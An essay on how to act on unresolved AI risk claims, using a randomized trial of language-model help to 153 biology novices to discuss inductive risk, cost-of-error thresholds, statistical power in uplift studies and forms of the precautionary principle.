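# How to act on unresolved AI risk claims when the costs of being wrong are unclear

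## What makes an AI risk claim unresolved

An AI risk claim is a statement that some AI system, or some way of building or using AI, creates a hazard. A few such claims are settled, such as the claim that chatbots sometimes give wrong answers in a confident tone. Many others concern harms that have not happened yet, or that would be hard to trace to AI if they did, such as the claims that a chatbot could help an amateur make a biological weapon or that a future system could escape its operators' control. Experts look at the same evidence for these claims and disagree. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) warned the state's governor that powerful AI without safeguards could cause severe and sometimes irreversible harm, but added that experts disagree on how probable this is.

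An AI risk claim is unresolved when current evidence neither establishes it nor rules it out, and informed people disagree about it. An unresolved claim doesn't have to have a probability near 50%, since someone can think it quite improbable and still see no way to rule it out.

Companies and governments often have to act before a risk claim is settled. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all tightened their precautions against biological misuse. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. They acted without having shown that the models would give such help.

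### Claim, evidence and decision

The claim behind those precautions is that large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, materially help novices with dangerous laboratory work. That claim is true or false whatever anyone thinks of it. The evidence is whatever bears on its truth, such as test scores, experiments with volunteers or the judgement of virologists. Bommasani and colleagues also count simulations and historical comparisons, because the science of evaluating AI is still immature. The decision is what somebody then does, which might be to filter a model's answers, delay its release or do nothing.

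People easily confuse the three when they argue. Some go from "there is no proof" to "there is no need to act", but the second is a claim about a decision and needs further premises about costs. People who favour a precaution can make the reverse mistake and start to speak as if the hazard were proven.

Anyone who acts on an unresolved claim can make two kinds of error. A false alarm (a false positive, or type I error) is treating a hazard as real when it is absent. A miss (a false negative, or type II error) is treating a hazard as absent when it is real. These labels depend on how the claim is worded. If the claim is "the hazard is real", a developer's false alarm can result in a model that refuses a student's harmless biology question. If the claim is reworded as "the model is safe", the labels swap, which causes much confusion when people from different fields discuss these errors.

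The harms that follow from each error matter even to someone who cares only about getting the facts right, since many philosophers hold that these harms should affect how much evidence one demands (the argument from inductive risk).

### Risk, Knightian uncertainty and deep uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight complained in 1921 that people confuse two different conditions. In the first, which economists call risk, people know the possible outcomes and the probability of each, as in roulette. In the second, now called Knightian uncertainty, they can list the outcomes but have no basis for assigning probabilities to them. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) borrows an example from the social theorist Jon Elster, who asked whether Norway will be a democracy or a dictatorship in the year 3000. A political scientist under pressure could produce a probability,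 but probably no one would act on it.

According to Sunstein, the standard view in economics is that Knightian uncertainty does not exist, because one can always infer a probability from the odds people would accept on a bet. Elster's example is meant to show that this number exists but carries no information worth acting on. Sunstein also describes a middle case, bounded uncertainty, in which people know only that a probability lies within a range, such as 10% to 20%. Under ignorance, which is more severe than Knightian uncertainty, people cannot even list the harms they might face.

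Deep uncertainty is a wider notion. It covers situations in which the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the model of how things work, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. Imagine a coastal town deciding how high to build a sea wall that has to last a century. Its advisers use rival models of melting ice, the models give different odds of a flood, and even with a single agreed forecast the residents would go on arguing about what their beach is worth compared with the houses behind it. More data on tides would help with part of this and would leave the quarrel about the beach where it was. (Analysts have developed methods for choosing policies in such conditions without agreed probabilities.)

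The claim about novices fits this last description best. Specialists dispute the mechanism, with some thinking that novices are held back by a lack of information and others by a lack of hands-on skill. They also give very different odds of a disaster and disagree about how much open scientific help society should give up for more security.

### Four ways in which the cost of a mistake can be unclear

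Uncertainty about how much harm a mistake would do is a separate problem from uncertainty about whether a claim is true, and it takes several forms.

The size of the harm may be unknown. If models do help novices, the worst consequence of missing that risk is a man-made epidemic. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and specialists how likely it was that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200, which makes the expected harm from a miss very hard to estimate.

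In other cases, both errors are plainly bad, but it is unknown which is worse. One example is the claim that freely downloadable models give computer criminals an advantage. Wrongly dismissing it leaves criminals with the tools, while wrongly acting on it takes the same tools away from the people who defend hospitals and banks. Sunstein makes the general point that precautions against worst cases can create risks of their own and can remove very large benefits.

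The consequences may also depend on the action taken. Suppose a developer releases a model on the assumption that it does not help novices, and a trial some months later shows that it does. In a post for METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial described below, argues that a few months of raised risk may be tolerable if the developer can still tighten the model's safeguards. Righetti adds that this reasoning fails for a release that nobody can reverse. The claim and the evidence are the same in both cases, but the mistake does far more harm when the release is irreversible.

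Finally, people may agree on every effect and still rank the errors differently because they hold different values. One example is the claim that AI companions make lonely people lonelier. If it is false, restricting companions takes a comfort away from adults who chose it, but if it is true, inaction leaves vulnerable people to get worse. People who put personal liberty first will disagree with those who put protection first about which mistake is worse, and experiments on loneliness can't resolve that disagreement.

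### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test of the claim about novices. Earlier laboratory studies were very small. A table in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists one with eight participants and another with ten. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and "uplift" means how much more people can do with a model than without one.

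In the summer of 2025 the team, most of it from the non-profit Active Site, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off. For eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory on five tasks that together simulate producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They got goals and safety training but no protocols or human help. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. Before the work began, the team publicly registered its main measure, the share of participants who completed the three core tasks.

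In the group with models, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) managed it, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759).

The models looked somewhat better on smaller measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked across the tasks, a larger share of the model group than of the internet group reached the step. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

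Because so few people finished the core sequence, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. Given their model and data, there is a 95% probability that the true multiplier lies between 0.74, which would reduce the chance of success by about a quarter, and 2.62. They put the probability of any benefit at 85.5%. The team had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the registered comparison.

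### Why the question is still open

The trial did rule out a strong version of the claim, that the models of mid-2025 could turn ordinary beginners into competent virus builders within eight weeks, because 73 of the 77 beginners with access to them failed. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* says only that the result gives the team "some confidence there was not a large effect".

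The trial team had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but so few participants in either group succeeded that the trial lost most of its power to detect a moderate effect. The team later calculated that if models had doubled the odds of finishing the core sequence, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only 36% of the time. The finding of no significant difference therefore doesn't show that models had no effect.

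The claim is also unresolved because "materially" has no agreed meaning. Hong and colleagues note that the field has no consensus on what counts as meaningful uplift for novices. Even if the true multiplier were known to be exactly 1.4, some biosecurity specialists would call that a material increase in a very dangerous ability, while others would call it negligible compared with the difficulty of the whole enterprise. The trial could not settle that disagreement.

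Results away from the laboratory bench look very different. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices hard biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to models, mostly of the same generation as those in the laboratory trial, were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The lower end of that interval is just above the upper end of the laboratory trial's. The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things, correct answers on a screen and finished work at a bench, but anyone assessing real misuse has to decide how much weight to give each. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes the evidence on laboratory tasks as mixed.

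Neither setting matches real-world conditions. The laboratory trial supplied the materials and simplified some of the tasks, which would make success easier than it would be for an amateur working alone. But its participants had only four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded a picture of their work to ask what had gone wrong. A determined person with more practice might get more out of the same models. Righetti says in the METR post that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the real-world effect.

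The largest gap, though, is that the models have changed. Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case at the frontier. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models have gained most on difficult test tasks, which researchers suspect matter for real-world risk. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It re-examined the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks and found that the mid-2025 models had made several serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. In one of the core tasks, many people went wrong at a planning step that needs only a computer, before their manual skill mattered. By their last attempt, only 29 of the 77 people in the model group had a plan that could have worked, and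 12 of those 29 succeeded.

That is a success rate of 41%, so manual skill was not the impassable barrier that some readers had inferred from the headline figures. The rate is probably an overestimate, since the people who planned well may also have been better at lab work. Newer models give better advice, but no study has yet shown that novices do better with it. Still, if bad advice caused many of the failures, the 2025 result is a poor guide to the 2026 models.

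Informed people still disagree. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue from long laboratory experience that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills, so inexperience is weak protection. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that getting from genetic material to a working virus is not simple at all. The forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed had expected 27% of the model group to finish the core tasks, five times the true figure. The experiment was careful and its result surprised most of the respondents, but when 65 of them gave new estimates after seeing it, 26 lowered their probability of a large outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

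Repeating the trial with current models is the obvious remedy, but no such result seems to have appeared by early November 2026. The closest is a small study in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection, an AI developer. Reflection compared how well its new model Beam and an existing model, Kimi K3, helped novices plan the reconstruction of a virus, without any laboratory work. The result was not statistically significant, and a single outlier affected it. This does not support Reflection's conclusion that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors", because the study was too small to rule out a difference between the models, and comparing them with each other does not show what either adds to an ordinary internet search. Reflection's own laboratory trials, which it intends for more capable models, are at an early stage.

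## How the costs of error set the bar of evidence

The trial of 153 novices did not settle whether chatbots help amateurs build a virus, but companies and governments still have to decide how much evidence would be enough to act on. Philosophers of science have argued since about 1950 that the answer depends partly on how bad a mistake would be. This reasoning, known as the argument from inductive risk, is the usual justification for requiring less proof of a hazard when missing it would be terrible. It works well when people know roughly how bad each error would be, but it can fail to give an answer when they don't.

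### The argument from inductive risk

The classic statement comes from Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Others had already pointed out that scientists choose their topics and have prejudices. Rudner thought this too weak, because a defender of value-free science can answer that choosing a topic happens before the science starts, and that a good scientist keeps prejudice out of the work. Rudner wanted to find a value judgement inside the reasoning itself, and argued from these premises:

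1. No evidence proves a scientific hypothesis completely.
2. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job.
3. To accept a hypothesis, they have to decide that the evidence for it is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad it would be, ethically, to be wrong.

If Rudner is right, scientists make value judgements simply by doing science. A laboratory should want very strong evidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient, since a mistake could kill people, but it needs much less to accept that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project physicists had required for the hypothesis that their first bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in those terms.

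The drug hypothesis is a claim of safety, so the danger of a mistake raises the bar for accepting it. For a claim worded as "the hazard is real", the same danger lowers the bar. (The two are not exact mirror images, because someone can decline to accept that a drug is safe without accepting that it is poisonous.)

The philosopher Carl Hempel named the argument in a 1965 essay, which Douglas (2000) takes as a starting point in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*. Hempel listed four outcomes of applying a rule for accepting hypotheses: accepting a truth, rejecting a falsehood, accepting a falsehood and rejecting a truth. He argued that nobody can judge whether such a rule is good without first judging how good or bad each outcome would be. But he also insisted that values do not support a hypothesis. For example, a chemical might be expensive to ban, but that isn't evidence that it is harmless.

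Douglas extended the argument from the final conclusion to the work that leads up to it. One example is a study of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, that toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978. They dosed rats for two years, then examined slides of the rats' livers for tumours, and regulators relied heavily on the results. Other specialists read the same slides in 1980, for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and in 1990, for the paper industry. Among the 50 female rats on the middle dose, the first reading found tumours in 20, the second in 27 and the third in nine. The seven pathologists who did the 1990 reading could not agree, so they decided by majority vote.

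A pathologist who calls every borderline slide harmless will raise few false alarms but miss some cancers, which leads to laxer regulation. Calling them all cancerous would catch more cancers but raise more false alarms, and lead to stricter regulation. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after a 1990 reading of slides from a dioxin study. A regulator who sees only the final tumour count can't tell how the borderline slides were classified, so the weighing of errors can't be left until that stage.

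Letting the costs of error set the bar of evidence can look like a licence for wishful thinking. Douglas tried to prevent that in a 2009 book by distinguishing two roles for values. *The scope of inductive risk* (Magnus, 2021) restates the distinction in terms of conditional costs. Having cancer is bad, but that is no reason to believe or disbelieve that one has it. Failing to believe it when it is true is also bad, and this cost can properly affect how much evidence a patient waits for before seeing a doctor. In Douglas's terms, the badness of having cancer would play a direct role in deciding what to believe, which is illegitimate, while the cost of failing to believe it plays an indirect role by setting the bar.

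### Is inconclusive evidence enough to bring in values?

Hardly anyone disputes that scientific evidence is inconclusive. Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, argue that Rudner and Douglas infer too much from this. In their view, scientists use a significance test only to decide whether a pattern in the data is real enough to count as evidence, and accept a substantive claim later, after several methods have eliminated the rival explanations, which they can do by purely scientific standards. Uygun Tunç and Tunç add that disputes about values are harder to settle than disputes about facts, so scientists would find it harder to agree if they let social values into science.

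A mature field should treat a question that can wait this way. The claim about novices is different because the models change faster than anyone can repeat the experiments. Douglas concedes that the consequences of error stop mattering once the chance of error is tiny, as with the chance of being hit by a meteorite. The argument is therefore strongest for claims like those about AI risk, where the doubt is large and the decision can't be postponed.

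### Reporting probabilities or hedged claims instead

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, disputed the premise that scientists accept hypotheses at all. Suppose a laboratory tests a sample from a batch of polio vaccine and finds no active virus. Jeffrey pointed out that the evidence needed to accept the whole batch as safe depends on whether a doctor is going to give it to children or a vet is going to give it to pet monkeys. Evidence that is good enough for the monkeys may not be good enough for the children, so a single verdict can't serve both. Always applying the strictest standard would be wrong for the monkeys. Jeffrey concluded that the scientist should state a probability and let the doctor and the vet each combine it with their own stakes.

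A single AI risk claim can bear on several decisions. The claim that models help novices cause harm, for example, could bear on whether to filter a few answers, delay a release, or make it a crime to publish a model's weights (the numbers needed to run it). These measures have very different costs, so it makes little sense to ask whether the evidence is "sufficient" without saying which measure it is meant to justify.

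Rudner had anticipated the objection, arguing that a scientist who reports that the probability is p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p, so the problem returns. Jeffrey answered that scientists should no more accept hypotheses about probabilities than any others, but admitted that this was a serious difficulty and that real science looks nothing like the proposal. Textbooks on electrodynamics present Maxwell's equations as laws, without probabilities.

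Jeffrey seems to be right, as a narrow point of logic, that someone can be 70% confident of rain without accepting a theory about their own confidence. But the 85.5% probability of some benefit in the novice trial holds only under a particular statistical model, and the team had to decide that the model was good enough before publishing the number. A different model might have produced a different number, with consequences for anyone who relied on it. *Subconscious value influences on science*, summarizing Douglas's position, notes that researchers can't leave every such choice to their readers because the results would become hard to interpret.

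Uygun Tunç and Tunç also discuss a related objection from the philosopher Gregor Betz, that scientists can accept hypotheses without making value judgements if they qualify them. They can state their uncertainty or make a claim conditional on an assumption. With enough hedging, a claim becomes so secure that nobody needs to ask what harm would follow if it were false.

It is hard to know how far to hedge a claim. "Models might help some novices" is very safe to accept but doesn't help a company choose between two release dates. Making the claim more useful means accepting a greater risk of being wrong, and deciding how much risk to accept is again a decision about the bar of evidence. Similarly, a team that reports 99% intervals will be wrong less often than one that reports 95% intervals, but its ranges will be wider and less informative. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value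 judgments*, Steele agrees that critics were right to fault Rudner's original argument. But after broadening the argument's assumption about how scientists report results, Steele still concludes that scientists who advise policy makers cannot avoid value judgements.

How much of the argument holds depends on whether it is about what scientists must do or what they should do. Dressel (2022), in *Inductive risk*, imagines a perfect scientist who always updates probabilities correctly. Dressel finds that nothing forces this scientist to use moral values in any way that refutes the ideal of value-free science, but that the scientist should sometimes use them anyway. That seems right. Probabilities and hedges do not remove every value judgement, but they make most of them easier to see, which is a good reason for AI researchers to publish both.

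### Separate standards for belief and action

In *Must the scientist make value judgements?* (1984), an essay that goes back to 1960, Isaac Levi defended the view that scientists can accept and reject hypotheses without consulting their preferences about the consequences. This view separates accepting a hypothesis as true from acting on it. *The Limits of Conventional Justification* describes Levi's standard for belief as a fixed threshold, the same for accepting a claim as for accepting its negation, so that nobody can trade one error against the other. It objects that researchers look for truths that matter to some larger inquiry, and that a single threshold for every claim ignores this.

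Levi's distinction is useful even without the fixed threshold. It describes how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google tightened their precautions in 2025 without claiming that their models help novices. A researcher can believe that the evidence for a hazard is weak and still support a measure against it that imposes little burden.

Douglas objects to leaving the consequences of error for other people to weigh, because the public treats scientists as authorities. If a respected laboratory announces that it does not accept that a hazard exists, some people will take this as permission to ignore the hazard, whatever the laboratory meant. Douglas thinks a scientist who can foresee this is responsible for it, as anyone else would be. MacGillivray (2019), in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, would prefer risk assessors to estimate the facts as neutrally as they can, describe the uncertainty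 formally, and then bring in explicit values when deciding what to do.

For someone deciding about an AI risk, the debate is mostly about who should weigh the costs of error. Rudner and Douglas give part of that job to the scientist. Jeffrey gives it to whoever uses the probability, and MacGillivray gives it to an explicit decision step. Nobody in the debate claims that a sensible bar of evidence for action could ignore those costs.

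### The simple threshold

Let p be the credence that the hazard is real, F the cost of a false alarm, and M the cost of a miss. Assume for now that correct decisions cost nothing.

Someone who acts pays F if the hazard turns out to be absent, which has probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − p)F. Someone who does not act pays M if the hazard is real, so the expected cost of not acting is pM. Acting is the cheaper choice when

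(1 − p)F < pM,

which rearranges to

p > F/(F + M).

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm (F = 1, M = 50), the threshold is 1/51, or about 0.02. It then makes sense to act on a hazard that one thinks is 97% likely to be imaginary. Only this ratio matters, so neither error has to be measured in dollars or lives. Jeffrey used the same kind of calculation to reconstruct a passage in Plato where Socrates defends looking for knowledge that may be unobtainable. If the knowledge is worth 1,000 times the effort of searching, the search is rational even with a 0.001 probability of success.

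Correct decisions usually cost something too, because a precaution costs money even when the hazard is real, and it rarely prevents all the harm. The formula still works if F stands for the extra cost of acting when the hazard is absent, and M for the extra cost of *not* acting when it is present. Suppose the harm is 50, and a precaution that costs 1 would prevent half of it. If the hazard is real, the total loss is 50 without the precaution and 1 + 25 = 26 with it. M is therefore 24 and F is 1, so the threshold rises from about 0.02 to 1/25, or 0.04. A less effective precaution needs stronger evidence, even when the hazard is just as bad.

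### What happens when nobody knows the cost of a miss

Now keep F at 1 and suppose that informed people put M anywhere between 5 and 500. A range this wide is not far-fetched for AI risks, given that forecasters' probabilities for a large man-made outbreak already differed by a factor of 200. Consider someone whose credence in the hazard is 0.05:

| Cost of a miss (M) | Threshold for acting | Decision at a credence of 0.05 |
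| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.167 | Don't act |
| 19 | 0.05 | Either |
| 50 | 0.020 | Act |
| 500 | 0.002 | Act |

At a credence of 0.05, acting and not acting break even when a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. Two people who agree on the evidence and share that credence can therefore reach opposite conclusions, without either making a mistake in reasoning, if one thinks a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm and the other thinks it is 30 times as bad.

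More evidence about the hazard may not help them much. If a new study lowers both credences from 0.05 to 0.04, the break-even point moves from 19 to 24, and they still disagree. A study would bring everyone in the range to the same decision only if it pushed the credence above 0.167 or below 0.002. Between those values, the decision depends on M, which an experiment on novices in a laboratory does not measure.

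Averaging the estimates requires a probability for each value of M, which people often lack, and it can let the highest estimate dominate. If M is equally likely to be 5 or 500, its average is 252.5 and the threshold is about 0.004, but almost all of that average comes from the 500. Someone could lower the threshold further by making up a larger number, without adding any evidence. Averaging makes even less sense if the two figures express different moral views, because then M has no true value to be uncertain about.

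In defending the argument, Douglas writes that values are a necessary part of the reasoning when people can foresee the consequences of error. Where the consequences are hard to foresee, Douglas leaves the matter to debate over individual cases. That qualification is small in a paper on dioxin, where everyone knew that errors would lead to too much or too little regulation, but it applies to a large part of the subject of AI risk.

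### Huw Price's low bar

The philosopher Huw Price thinks a rough idea of the costs is enough in the most important case, that of a possible disaster. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), Price defends the rule that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. The essay criticises a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and concentrate on the harms AI already causes. Price objects that the editors dismissed the risk of catastrophe without anything like the certainty they would need to do so, but doesn't claim they were wrong about its probability.

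Price's main comparison is the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing seven people, after engineers had warned that the rubber seals in its boosters might fail in the cold. NASA managers had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while the agency's engineers put the real figure at about 1 in 100. An AI catastrophe could kill everyone, so Price looks to the stricter standard of commercial aviation and suggests its rate of roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. People who want to set the AI risk aside therefore have to show that it is extremely improbable, which is a much heavier burden of proof than the one on people who want it taken seriously.

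Price considers two objections. The first is that the probabilities are contested and come from expert judgement. Price replies that this is normal in risk management, and that there is no alternative to working with them when a choice is unavoidable. The second is that the slogan would forbid almost anything, since a critic can always imagine a big enough disaster (philosophers call this Pascal's mugging). Price grants that this worry is reasonable in general but thinks it irrelevant to AI, because the probabilities that experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

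This is a convincing case against ignoring the risk. It needs only a rough idea of M, because taking a risk seriously means funding some research and listening to the people who raise the alarm, and if they are wrong, the loss is some money and attention. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 10,000 and an inquiry costs 1. If the inquiry were sure to avert the whole catastrophe, the threshold for holding it would be a credence of about 0.0001. That assumption is too generous, since an inquiry prevents nothing unless somebody acts on its findings, but even an inquiry with a 1% chance of averting the catastrophe would be worth holding at a credence of about 0.01.

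The slogan is much less informative about expensive measures. If a long halt to AI development would avert the same catastrophe but cost 1,000 when the hazard is absent, the threshold is 1,000/11,000, or about 0.09. A person with a credence of 0.03 should then want the research and oppose the halt. People who quote Price's rule in support of a halt have to defend a figure for F as well as for M.

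Price's example of a high bar is the criminal court, which puts the burden of proof on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is so bad. An emergency room, by contrast, accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack. Some AI risk claims resemble the courtroom more than the emergency room. Restricting freely downloadable models, for instance, would take them away from defenders as well as criminals. A mistake in either direction could therefore end in disaster, so "big bang, low bar" supports both sides. If F and M could each be anywhere between 5 and 500, the threshold could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.99, a range too wide to guide a decision.

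The claim about AI companions and loneliness is less dramatic, but the evidence needed also depends on the action being considered. Limited evidence is a reasonable basis for studying the claim or warning users, while a ban calls for better evidence.

### Error rates in uplift studies

Researchers trade false alarms against misses when they choose a study's size and statistical tests, before they have any results. The significance level is the probability that a test reports an effect when none exists, and researchers usually set it at 5%. The power is the probability that the test detects a real effect of a given size. Douglas explains that making a given test stricter reduces false alarms but increases misses, and that the only way to reduce both is to run a bigger or better study. That is expensive in toxicology, where a two-year cancer study with 200 rats cost roughly $3 million in the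 1990s.

Most researchers take the 5% significance level from convention. Rudner quotes a statistics textbook that says there is "nothing sacred" about the common levels, which became established without a rigid theoretical justification. Magnus adds that a student who applies such a convention without understanding it is not expressing personal values. The trade-off between false positives and false negatives belongs to the community, or to earlier researchers who made it for other purposes.

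Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, want to replace these habits in studies of harmful uplift. They argue that missing a model that helps someone cause a catastrophe is worse than a false alarm, so a study should have at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect of safety concern, at the usual 5% significance level. As an example of such an effect, they suggest a U of 5 or more, where U is the performance of people with the model divided by the performance of people without it.

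A study with 95% power and a 5% significance level has a 5% chance of missing an effect of the size it was designed to detect, and the same chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. This is better than the 80% power that many researchers settle for, which allows a 20% chance of a miss. But if a miss is much worse than a false alarm, it would make sense to accept, say, a 10% chance of a false alarm in return for fewer misses.

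The smallest effect of concern matters more than the statistical power. Suppose 6.6% of novices succeed without a model, as in the internet group of the laboratory trial. The standard formula for comparing two proportions shows that detecting a fivefold increase with 95% power takes about 53 people per group, fewer than the trial had. Detecting a doubling takes about 526 per group. Someone who thinks that doubling the number of capable bioterrorists would be a disaster can't accept U = 5 as the cut-off and would need the larger study, which costs many times as much.

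Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend lenient corrections for multiple comparisons. A study that measures 20 independent outcomes at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even if the model has no effect. The traditional Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which gives 0.25% here. That keeps false alarms rare, but a test that had a 5% chance of missing a real effect before the correction has about a 28% chance after it. Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to report corrected and uncorrected results together with the size of each effect. Readers can then apply their own bar of evidence, much as Jeffrey's doctor and vet do.

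Their proposal pays less attention to the opposite danger, a false alarm. When nobody succeeds without the model, U is infinite, and they treat this as a sign that the model gives people a new capability and deserves the highest level of scrutiny. In a small study, that could happen by luck. If none of ten people succeed without a model and one of ten succeeds with it, that one person's success makes U infinite. Whether such a false alarm is tolerable depends on what the scrutiny leads to, and a few more experiments would be a much smaller burden than a cancelled release.

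Vaccaro and colleagues' last recommendation is to require an equivalence test before anyone claims that a model is safe, because a non-significant result may only mean that the study was too small. Researchers state in advance how large an effect would matter, then test whether the data rule out effects that large or larger. An inconclusive study fails this test, so the burden of proof falls on the person who claims safety. Reflection would have needed such a test to support its claim of no material uplift.

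In the laboratory trial, whether the models of mid-2025 pass depends on the bound. The 95% range for the pooled multiplier went up to 2.62, so they pass if only a fivefold increase matters but fail if a doubling does. In the computer-based study, the range went up to 6.87, so they fail on either bound.

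## Precautionary approaches

Precautionary principles are a family of rules that permit or require protective action before anyone has proven a hazard. They apply to policy the idea behind an equivalence test, which puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that a model is safe. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, these rules stem partly from regret about cases such as asbestos, where regulators often disregarded a possible harm because nobody had proven the link. The proof often came too late to prevent severe damage.

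A precautionary principle is attractive when nobody knows how bad each mistake would be, because it seems to settle in advance which mistake to risk. It works much better when most of the danger comes from one kind of mistake.

### Three forms of the principle

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", states may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. This is known as the weak form because it rules out one reason for delay but leaves the choice of measures open.

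The strong form comes from a meeting of 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. Their statement, published in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment". The harm doesn't have to be serious or irreversible, and the activity's proponent bears the burden of proof. The participants also wanted an open and democratic process that considers all the alternatives, including doing nothing.

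*The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) distinguishes a third, "super-strong" form of the precautionary principle. Its example is Blackwelder's 2002 formulation, which would prevent a suspect activity "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur".

| Form | Who bears the burden of proof? | How much proof? | Do costs count? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
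| Weak (Rio) | Nobody in particular | Action doesn't have to wait for full certainty of harm | Yes, measures must be cost-effective |
| Strong (Wingspread) | The proponent | Not specified | Not mentioned |
| Proof of no harm | The proponent | Evidence that the damage will not occur | Not mentioned, and the wording leaves little room for them |

The laboratory trial of 153 novices would mean something different under each form. Under the weak form, developers could not use its inconclusive result to justify delaying an inexpensive measure, such as filtering a few answers about virology. Under the strong form, developers would have to show that their models don't help novices much, and whether they had done so would depend, as in an equivalence test, on how large an effect matters. Under the third form, no trial would be enough, since even a huge study leaves some chance of a small effect.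 Kaivanto points out that this standard is stricter than even "beyond reasonable doubt" in American law, which corresponds to a probability above 99% but below 100%.

Critics often attack the strong form as if it demanded absolute proof of safety. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a common misconception, because the usual idea is that proponents of an activity should prove it safe up to some threshold, instead of opponents having to prove it harmful to a similar standard. American air pollution law shifted the burden of proof in this way in 1990. Before then, the Environmental Protection Agency had to show that a hazardous pollutant was likely to do harm at the levels found in the environment. The new law required the best available controls on more than 180 pollutants, except any that somebody clearly showed to be harmless.

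The burden of proof also affects how much anyone learns about a risk. The encyclopedia cites legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri, who argues that companies have a reason to gather information if they must show that a product is safe, but may deliberately avoid gathering it if the product counts as safe until proven otherwise. This seems one of the better arguments for the strong form in AI, where the developer has access to a model months before anyone else.

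Opponents of precaution have proposed the reverse default. Kaivanto quotes Adam Thierer's idea of "permissionless innovation", which allows new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that they will cause serious harm. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, has urged policymakers to take this approach to AI. Kaivanto describes its proposal as a mirror image of the super-strong form.

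### Gardiner's restricted case for avoiding the worst

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends a simple rule for a limited set of cases, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad (decision theorists call this maximin). Anyone who followed it everywhere would give up enormous gains to make the worst case very slightly better. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, Gardiner therefore borrows from the political philosopher John Rawls and applies the rule only under four conditions:

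1. Nobody can know how likely the outcomes are, or any estimate is extremely insecure.
2. The people deciding care relatively little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The options that the rule rejects have unacceptable possible outcomes.
4. The threats are realistic.

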